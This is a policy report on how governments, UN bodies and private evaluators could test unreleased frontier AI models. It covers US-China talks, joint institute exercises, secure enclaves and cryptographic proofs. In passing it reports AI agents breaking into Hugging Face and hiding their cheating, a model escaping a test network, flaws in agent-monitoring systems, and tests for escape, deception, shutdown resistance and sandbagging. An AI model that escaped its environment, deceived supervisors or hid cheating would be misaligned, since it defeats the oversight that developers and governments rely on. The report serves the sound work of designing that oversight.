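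Model testing entered the public discussion mainly through Bessent. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would mean sharing advice on how to test, and CAICT could explain its benchmark design without giving Americans access to an unreleased Chinese model.

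Testing is less prominent in Chinese accounts. Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, listed three subjects for the November dialogue after speaking to people involved in the Chinese side of the talks: how to classify and grade risks, how to report incidents, and how to give China and other countries a fuller part in AI governance, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Ambassador Xie Feng called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture at the same New York dinner where Bessent spoke, but only Bessent raised model testing.

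Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. On 20 November Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but nobody explained what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

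None of the reported results from Shenzhen concerned model testing. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. It is unclear whether the officials met that day, or whether the governments regarded the leaders' talks as the exchange they had promised by November. Bessent's speech therefore shows that Washington wanted to discuss testing methods, but not that the two governments did so.

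Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

### What rivals could share without sharing models

Rivals can cooperate on AI safety without testing each other's models. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, when they overtook British researchers. They also examined whether cooperation between governments in four areas would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

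They concluded that verification and shared protocols would be easier than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification confirms an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. An evaluation is riskier because it usually uncovers something new. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know.

Kinds of evaluation work also differ in risk. The table sets out examples from their discussion, starting with those that reveal least.

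| What the rivals would do together | Access to a rival's model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Study the theory of evaluation | None | Little risk of leaks about current systems |
| Build general test software | None | Hidden backdoors in shared code |
| Write tests for false or biased content | None | Developers may train towards a better score |
| Share ways to bring out a model's best performance | None | The rival's own models may improve |
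| Design tests of cyberattack skills | None | Questions may expose national security secrets |
| Test a model together | Privileged access | Someone may compromise the model or the test system |

Sharing methods is not always safe, even when neither side gets access to the other's models. Bessent's proposed exchange could cover how many times to repeat a test and how to report uncertainty without helping either side's weapons programmes. It would become much more sensitive if officials explained exactly how they get a model to attack a network.

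Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of rivals cooperating on evaluations and left the benefits for later work. They do not conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating, and their findings can't show whether a risky joint test would be worth it. They also wrote in early 2025, before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which gave each government a stronger reason to learn how the other's models behave.

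The Cold War offers some precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, members could fly over each other's territory, but only in unarmed aircraft with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

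The closest parallel to admitting a rival's testers is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured the size of an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. They could do this without seeing the design of the bomb. A test of an AI model is harder to limit in this way, because an evaluator who can ask about one subject can often ask about others.

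### Whether mutual testing would be worth the risk

The best argument for mutual testing is that a government will not simply take its rival's word about an accident. Christopher LaRoche, in an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and thought it unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack. If Chinese testers had already watched an American model break out of a test network without being told to, Beijing would have some reason to believe that the same thing had happened again. An assurance from OpenAI or CAISI would persuade Beijing much less.

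This is a reason to test what a model tends to do rather than what it knows about weapons. Chinese evaluators could give an American AI agent ordinary tasks and see whether it leaves its test environment, deceives its supervisors or resists being switched off. They could do this by prompting the model on the developer's computers, with a limit on queries, and American evaluators could do the same in China. The tests would still reveal some dangerous abilities, because evaluators who see a model break out of a secure network learn that it can.

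The case against mutual testing is that it would add little to what each side can learn without it. American institutes can already test China's open models after release, and Chinese officials can read AISI's reports on American ones. The two governments could also exchange incident reports and test methods. Access before release would add a few weeks' warning and some first-hand knowledge. In return, a developer would have to show its newest model to the government it most fears, and it couldn't undo a leak.

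Officials would also have to agree. An American developer that admitted Chinese evaluators would risk a reaction from the US government at least as severe as the one over Fable 5, and China's proposed export rules could require a licence for any access beyond prompting. Either obstacle alone could make a developer refuse.

The case against admitting Chinese evaluators to unreleased American models is currently stronger than the case for it, because the United States would give up more than it received and neither side has much reason to trust the other. That could change if Chinese developers catch up and keep more of their weights private, since each country would then have models the other could examine only through mutual access. It could also change after a serious accident that crossed a border.

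Until then, the two countries could test whether they trust each other's methods on a model both already have. CAISI and CAICT could each run an agreed behavioural test on the published weights of Kimi K3 and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason together. No developer would have to open an unreleased model to either office.

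## Access for United Nations bodies and international testing networks

No United Nations body tests frontier models, though a developer that would refuse testers from a rival country might accept a body that answers to many governments. The UN has a scientific panel that reviews AI research and an annual conference where governments discuss AI, but neither has publicly asked a developer for an unreleased model. A separate network of government institutes tests models together, mainly to improve the institutes' testing methods.

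### What the UN panel can ask for

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and don't represent any government or employer. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's powers in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The panel must write one report a year by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and may also write shorter briefs and consult outside experts informally.

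The resolution gives the panel no power to request a model, internal test results or anything else from a developer, but it doesn't forbid the panel to accept them. If OpenAI offered the members a login to an unreleased model, they could call this an informal consultation, but a programme of new tests would go well beyond reviewing existing research. The panel is also limited to non-military AI. Many of AISI's tests measure skills useful to both criminals and armies, so the panel might have to argue with member states about which tests it could run.

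The panel has no obvious way to pay for a laboratory. The General Assembly told Secretary-General António Guterres to support it from existing resources. At a press conference early in 2026, a journalist asked how this would work when the United Nations was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres answered that he had no doubt about finding funds, according to the UN transcript.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of up to two days a year, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Executives including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Yossi Matias of Google Research took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*. These companies were willing to talk to the UN, but taking part in the conference doesn't give it access to their models.

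Many governments may care more about using models than about testing them. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) describes more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Washington's vote against the panel

The UN General Assembly adopted the scientific panel's founding resolution without a vote, and the Trump administration did not force one. The administration objected in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. United Nations records show that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial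 intelligence* (2026).

Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel "a significant overreach" and told the Assembly that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she said Washington would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

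Washington took this position against a panel that can only review research, consistent with the distrust of international bodies expressed in the AI Action Plan. It would probably react more strongly if an American developer let the panel test an unreleased model.

### The evidence the panel has used

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026 and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also found that the institutions needed to independently assess capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

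*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel contradicts itself by warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about capabilities. The criticism is fair, but the panel had few alternatives, because most of the detailed evidence about a closed model comes either from the developer or from someone the developer has given access. The panel plans to improve its evidence through consultations and work with scientists before its next annual report, due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

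The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dated 21 September, shows how much the panel can do without direct access. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to its summary, the panel used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. These sources allowed it to report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had tried to hide their cheating. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen what to disclose, and the panel had no way to check whether OpenAI's next model would behave better.

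Guterres then encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He was asking for their time and knowledge, which a developer can provide without giving the panel access to a model. A week earlier, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had written to developers, urging them and governments to rein in the technology (CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)).

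On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, and work towards a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Verification might eventually require access to models, but governments would first have to negotiate the framework.

### What Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

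OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI alone. He asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

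Amodei went further on testing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, stronger evaluation and verification systems, and international reporting of serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes his call for "common global standards for testing AI models" for misuse and loss of control.

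Neither Altman nor Amodei is reported to have offered an international body a model or private data. Developers could adopt everything Altman asked for without making such an offer. For example, if governments agreed on a standard test of whether an agent escapes from its test environment, OpenAI could run the test itself and publish the score. Incident reports would reveal more, but the developer would write them, and only after something had gone wrong. Amodei's request for verification comes closest to outside access, though a national institute or a private firm could do the verifying.

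Their earlier proposals suggest they would rather work with allies first. In June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules at a private lunch of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding outcome. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), the head of OpenAI also called for such a coalition. Developers might want every country to agree on standards but only allied governments to test the models.

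The American government opposed a larger role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that countries should build their own expertise and use international cooperation mainly to share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already received the White House's request to keep new models from British testers, they probably could not have offered those models to the UN.

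### How government institutes test models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has more practical testing experience than the UN. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members changed its name after meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

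China is not a member, and did not take part in any of the network's three published joint exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Differences in method affect the results |
| February 2025 | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | Two open-weight models | Whether safeguards work in ten languages | Safeguards vary by language, and automated grading needs human checks |
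| July 2025 | The same nine | Open and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive data, fraud and cyberattack tasks | Institutes need common methods for testing agents |

In the pilot exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the institutes ran the same model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared their approaches. The network reported lessons about the method instead of the model's scores. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

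None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased model. Llama 3.1 had been public for about four months when the institutes tested it. Open weights suited their purpose because each institute could run an identical copy, so a difference in scores would suggest a difference in method. They would have gained little by asking a developer for an unreleased model, so the exercises don't show that developers would refuse to provide one.

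If the network did ask for an unreleased model, a developer would have reasons to hesitate. Sharing the model with every member would give it to the AI Office, a regulator that can fine the developer. The United States was also not among the participants named in the second and third exercises, although its testing office has agreements with most leading American developers.

The closest thing to a multilateral test before release is still the 2024 testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by Britain and the United States. The two governments are allies, and each had its own relationship with each model's developer. Adding Kenya or France would require that developer's consent again.

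The network can spread good methods without that consent. Its members later met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces that document. An institute that has never received an unreleased model could use such guidance to prepare for one.

### Why a developer might refuse a UN tester

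The United States and China both belong to the UN, so a developer in either country would have to consider that anything it showed a UN tester might reach the other country's government. UN staff come from many countries, and the panel's 40 members come from at least 20, because its founding resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality.

Suppose each person with access adds an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a leak. A team of five would add about 0.5 per cent, and all 40 panel members about 4 per cent. A UN body could limit access to five people with security clearance, but governments left out of the team would then have less reason to trust its findings.

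The UN's immunity from national courts would make a confidentiality agreement difficult to enforce. An American developer might also need an export licence before showing a model's weights or internals to a largely foreign team.

A UN body would also have little to offer in return. It cannot close a market to a developer, as the EU can, and it has no record of useful tests like AISI's. If delay again costs $100 million and there is a 10 per cent chance of a $3 billion penalty from the home government, as in the earlier model of the developer's decision, a UN test would have to be worth more than $400 million to the developer before it would accept any added risk of a leak. A UN body has no laboratory, so it is unlikely to offer that much.

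Like AISI, a UN tester would have no power to punish a developer. But UN members could act on its findings, and the developer would have to expect regulators in Europe and elsewhere to read them.

The calculation may be different for a Chinese developer. China voted for the panel, and *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, favours UN-led governance and exchanges of safety evaluation methods for frontier models. A Chinese company that planned to publish its weights would also lose little by giving the UN a few weeks' notice. Beijing might welcome the chance to look more cooperative than Washington. However, no Chinese developer has publicly made such an offer, and China's draft export rules could require a licence to give the UN a copy of the weights.

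Refusing the UN access also does less to protect a model if hostile states can steal it anyway. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, a UN tester would add one route for theft to several that already exist, though a developer still has reason to avoid making theft easier.

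### What only a UN body could offer

Most countries have no frontier developer and no national institute that could test a closed model before release. The UN panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. Other countries therefore have to rely largely on tests by governments that have an interest in which models succeed.

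For example, a health ministry in Indonesia might have to choose between an American and a Chinese model for its hospitals. CAISI has published unfavourable findings about DeepSeek, but the ministry may suspect that an American office wants to discourage Chinese competition. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so they may not help either. If a UN body tested both models the same way, the ministry would have a comparison that neither supplier's government controlled.

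This kind of trust matters to many governments. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that would include them fairly. AISI may be more skilled than any UN tester would be for years, but a government outside the Western alliances could reasonably doubt that Britain would publish a finding that damaged its relationship with Washington.

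The UN would still have to earn this trust. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Tucker and colleagues point to the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the main summary line by line. It is unclear whether governments will have similar control over the AI panel's work. A finding about a dangerous model would lose much of its value if the developer's home government could soften it before publication.

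Even a well-run UN test would probably not persuade Washington, which rejected the panel before it had published anything. The developer would also get only part of the benefit, perhaps through easier sales in countries that trusted the result. The rest would go to governments and the public. As long as Washington objects and the UN has no testing staff, American developers have good reason to refuse the UN access.

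### Sharing results instead of models

A developer could give the UN information about an unreleased model without giving it the model. The panel's founding resolution allows this, because the panel may consult outside experts. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could brief the panel's members on a new model's test results. Guterres suggested something similar when he invited laboratories to engage.

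National institutes could pass on results too, as the Bletchley pledge envisaged. If AISI had tested an unreleased model, it could tell the panel that the model had completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, without revealing the prompts or the attack itself. If AISI had promised confidentiality, it would need the developer's permission.

The panel couldn't check such a summary by repeating the test. A developer might omit its worst results, and an institute might omit a finding that embarrassed an ally. The brief on Hugging Face suggests a partial remedy, since METR's investigation gave the panel some evidence that didn't come only from the companies. For a new model, the panel could ask two institutes with access to run the same test separately, then compare their reports. That would be better than one summary, though the developer would still decide which institutes had access.

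Some governments want a stronger institution. On 21 September, 22 countries adopted a declaration led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The countries proposed exploring an international body that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX. Verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold could be less intrusive than a full evaluation. An inspector might confirm, without prompting the model, that a named institute had run an agreed test and obtained a certain score.

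The General Assembly can consider the panel's future terms at a review during its session beginning in September 2027, and could give the panel a clearer role in receiving test results. But the Assembly's resolutions don't bind companies, so developers would have to cooperate or their governments would have to make them. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

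### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham promised at the UN to use it to pursue common international safety standards for AI, Butcher reports. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. On 30 November Burnham said AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he hoped for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post.

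The G20 has some advantages over the UN. Its members include the United States, China, France, Britain, the EU and the African Union, so it brings together the home governments of the main developers and several of the governments that want access. Britain could also draw on AISI's experience when it proposes common tests. But most UN member states have no seat of their own in the G20, which makes it less useful as a source of findings that every country would trust.

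Burnham reportedly wants standards and an agreement between governments. He has not publicly proposed a G20 testing body or asked developers to share their unreleased models with one. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has already rejected worldwide regulation of AI. Kratsios's preference for exchanging best practices seems to allow shared testing methods. Britain would probably find it easier to win American support for those than for an international right to test American models.

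## Ways to test a model without handing it over

A developer that will not give a foreign institute a copy of its model may still agree to testing under tighter conditions. The table compares five arrangements in which the evaluator never holds the weights.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sends | Where the model runs | What comes out | Publicly tried on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
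| Remote queries with zero data retention | Prompts | Developer's servers | Full answers | Yes |
| Supervised testing on the premises | Staff | Developer's servers | A report the developer has reviewed | Yes, by private evaluators |
| Sealed computing environment | Encrypted questions and a marking program | A machine that neither side can look into | An agreed result, such as a score | No, only on a small, old model |
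| Cryptographic proof | The test | Developer's servers | A score and a proof | No |
| Test by another government | Questions, or only a request for results | Developer's servers or that government's | A score or a report | Yes, though not with another country's secret questions |

Researchers were looking for such compromises well before 2025. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 taxonomy by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, who distinguished sampling a model's answers from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying the model. They also cite a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, who argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers who don't know how the developer built the model may misjudge why it behaved as it did.

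### Remote queries with zero data retention

Evaluators usually test unreleased models by querying them remotely. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. For o3, it gave testers both early versions and the final candidates for launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

The evaluator has to trust the developer to delete the evaluator's questions. Encryption protects a question on its way to the developer, but the server must decrypt it before the model can answer. An employee or an intruder could copy it then, and the evaluator could not tell. The evaluator could include a few questions about invented facts and check whether the developer's next model knows the answers. That might reveal that the developer had trained on the questions, but not that somebody had read them.

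The developer has to trust the evaluator not to distil the model or lose its login credentials. The developer can limit the damage by giving testers only the permissions they need and ending their access on a fixed date. Both are among the principles behind the security controls that Hurel and colleagues propose.

Remote testing is riskier when the model acts as an agent, because the evaluator often builds the network that contains it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that tests at two outside partners had exceeded their intended boundaries. At one partner, Irregular, a misconfiguration let models reach the public internet during tests that should have been isolated.

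### Supervised testing on the developer's premises

A developer can keep more control by having evaluators work on site, using its computers and under its supervision. It can then show them code, training records and other material that it wouldn't send over the internet.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, but they were not examining a new model's dangerous capabilities. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators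 could not independently disclose what it had removed.

If the developer controls every device, visiting evaluators can't remove the weights, but they can remember a training method. AI companies already worry that embedded evaluators might take such knowledge to rivals, and a foreign government's staff would report back to that government.

Supervised testing is risky for evaluators too, because the developer can record any secret questions they type into its laptop. It therefore suits an investigation of the developer's records better than a test that depends on keeping the questions secret. The American rule on deemed exports could also apply to foreign visitors.

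Another weakness is limited time. METR and a colleague from another nonprofit initially had only two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A foreign institute with a small team would have the same problem and would also have to send people abroad for every important release.

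### Sealed computing environments

In a sealed environment, or secure enclave, special processors keep a program's data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and both inspect its code. The program then loads the model, runs the test questions, marks the answers and releases only the score.

When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key held in the chip. This step, called remote attestation, lets each side check that the machine is running the program they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the institute sends its encrypted questions. Only the approved program can decrypt them, and it deletes both after the test.

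The main advantage is that an evaluator could use white-box methods without seeing the model's internals. For example, the program could run a sandbagging detector on the model's activations and release only the result.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran an early pilot with Anthropic and AISI using GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019. The pilot showed that the steps could work, but a frontier model runs across many chips, and the seal must also cover the connections between them. There seems to be no public account of anyone testing an unreleased frontier model this way.

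Both sides must trust the agreed program and the maker of the chip. An American developer and a British institute might both accept an Nvidia processor, but a Chinese institute might suspect that the US government could access its test questions.

The developer and the institute must also trust whichever of them has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys used for attestation. A developer with the machine in its building could try this to get the institute's questions, and an institute with the machine in its building could try it to get the weights. A data centre guarded by both sides would be safer, but somebody would have to build and pay for it.

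Marking errors in a sealed test are also hard to correct. If the marking program rejects a right answer because of unusual wording, nobody can read the answer and notice the mistake. Open-ended tests such as Zero Energy are even harder to run this way, since the whole simulated network would have to run inside the sealed environment and its designers couldn't watch what the agent did.

### Cryptographic proof

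A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given fingerprint got a particular score on a test, while keeping the weights secret.

The developer would first publish the fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer couldn't secretly substitute another model. It would then run the test and create the proof, which the institute could check on its own computer. The institute would have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer or a chip maker.

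The drawback for a foreign government is that the developer runs the test and so has to see the questions. Hiding both the questions and the weights requires another technique, such as secure multiparty computation, in which the two sides compute on scrambled data that neither can read alone. This is extremely slow. In 2023 the developers of one such system, PUMA, needed about five minutes to produce a single token, or word-fragment, with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take:

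200 × 500 × 5 minutes = 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days

Zero-knowledge proofs are faster. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proofs for 200 answers would take up to 50 hours. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need almost 4,000 hours, or about 160 days, on similar hardware. Newer methods are probably faster, and a developer could divide the work among many machines. But a test in which an agent works for 15 hours would need far more computation than 200 short answers.

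A valid proof doesn't show that the test questions were good or that the model performed as well as it could. It also doesn't show that customers get the same model, because they never see a closed model's weights and so can't compute its fingerprint. The developer would have to prove that separately, perhaps by attaching proofs to a sample of the answers customers receive.

### Tests by another government

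A foreign institute can also let the developer's home government do the testing. It might send its questions to CAISI, or ask for CAISI's existing results, as the Bletchley pledge anticipated. This is the easiest arrangement for an American developer, because the company doesn't have to trust anyone new.

The institute, however, has to trust CAISI with its questions and trust it to report the result truthfully. The US government might play down a danger in an American model, or keep a vulnerability secret to exploit it. The institute could ask CAISI to run the same questions on a released model that the institute can also test. Matching scores would show that CAISI had followed the instructions, but CAISI could still misreport the score of the unreleased model.

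A trusted third country might be a more neutral tester. Japan, for example, could ask AISI to put Japan's questions to an American model. AISI would have less reason than CAISI to protect the developer, though it would risk losing its own access if it passed on something embarrassing. Japan would also depend on AISI's relations with Washington. If it had relied on AISI for Mythos 5.1, it would have got nothing before launch.

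In the joint British and American tests of 2024, each institute had its own access, so neither tested on the other's behalf. Governments may share findings privately, but no government is publicly known to have run another's secret test questions on an unreleased frontier model.

### An example with 200 secret questions

Suppose a foreign institute has 200 biology questions based partly on classified research, and a developer has an unreleased model whose weights it keeps secret. If the model answered 150 of the questions correctly, the institute would estimate its accuracy at 75 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The table shows what each side would learn under three of the arrangements.

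| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the institute learns | What the institute can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries with zero data retention | Every question, if it looks while the model is answering | Every answer and the reasons for many of the mistakes | Whether the developer kept the questions |
| Sealed environment | That there were 200 biology questions and the model got 150 right | The total score | Whether the marking program misread any answers |
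| Test by the home government | Possibly the questions, but perhaps not who wrote them | Whatever score the home government reports | Whether that score is true |

Remote queries give the institute the most information, but not enough to copy much of the model. If the institute asked every question ten times, it would collect 2,000 answers, about 0.06 per cent of the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot.

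The sealed environment protects both the model's weights and the test questions better, provided the seal holds. A score between 0 and 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contain 8 trillion bits. Even if the institute had hidden malicious code in the marking program, that code could smuggle out almost nothing. The same limit protects the questions if the developer has tampered with the model.

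With only a total, though, the institute wouldn't know which 50 questions the model got wrong, or how much those questions matter for building a weapon. The program could instead release a mark for each question, which would raise the limit to 200 bits. An attacker would still need 40 billion such tests to extract the weights.

In the home-government test, the developer might see the institute's questions if CAISI ran them on the developer's servers. CAISI could mix them with its own so the developer couldn't tell which came from abroad. But CAISI would still see all 200 and learn what the institute knows about biology. A close ally might accept that, though a rival almost certainly wouldn't.

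The institute could also combine arrangements, for example by sending 150 unclassified questions remotely and keeping 50 classified ones for a sealed test. The smaller set would give a rougher estimate, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the model again got three-quarters right. For most institutes this seems better than sealing every question, because they could study the answers to the unclassified questions closely and still measure the abilities they worry about most.

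### Private evaluators inside the developer

A developer can let a private organisation examine its models and publish the findings, instead of building new machines. Foreign governments could then read the report without access to the models.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same, as the blogger Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

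Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that they had agreed to "self-police". The Accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing whether a company follows its procedures is also different from evaluating what a model can do.

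On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work supported its promise under the Accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. The table shows the announced terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Length | Publication |
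|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Four months, with six staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Not announced | Not announced |
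| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, with selected tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report; OpenAI may redact it, and it can't cover internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not announced | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

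Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI and METR had also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not yet settled its scope.

These agreements allow much more than prompting. The work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting what happens inside AI models, appears to be white-box testing of a closed model. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluators piloting such testing. OpenAI had evidently become willing to let chosen outsiders examine its models' internals in its own offices.

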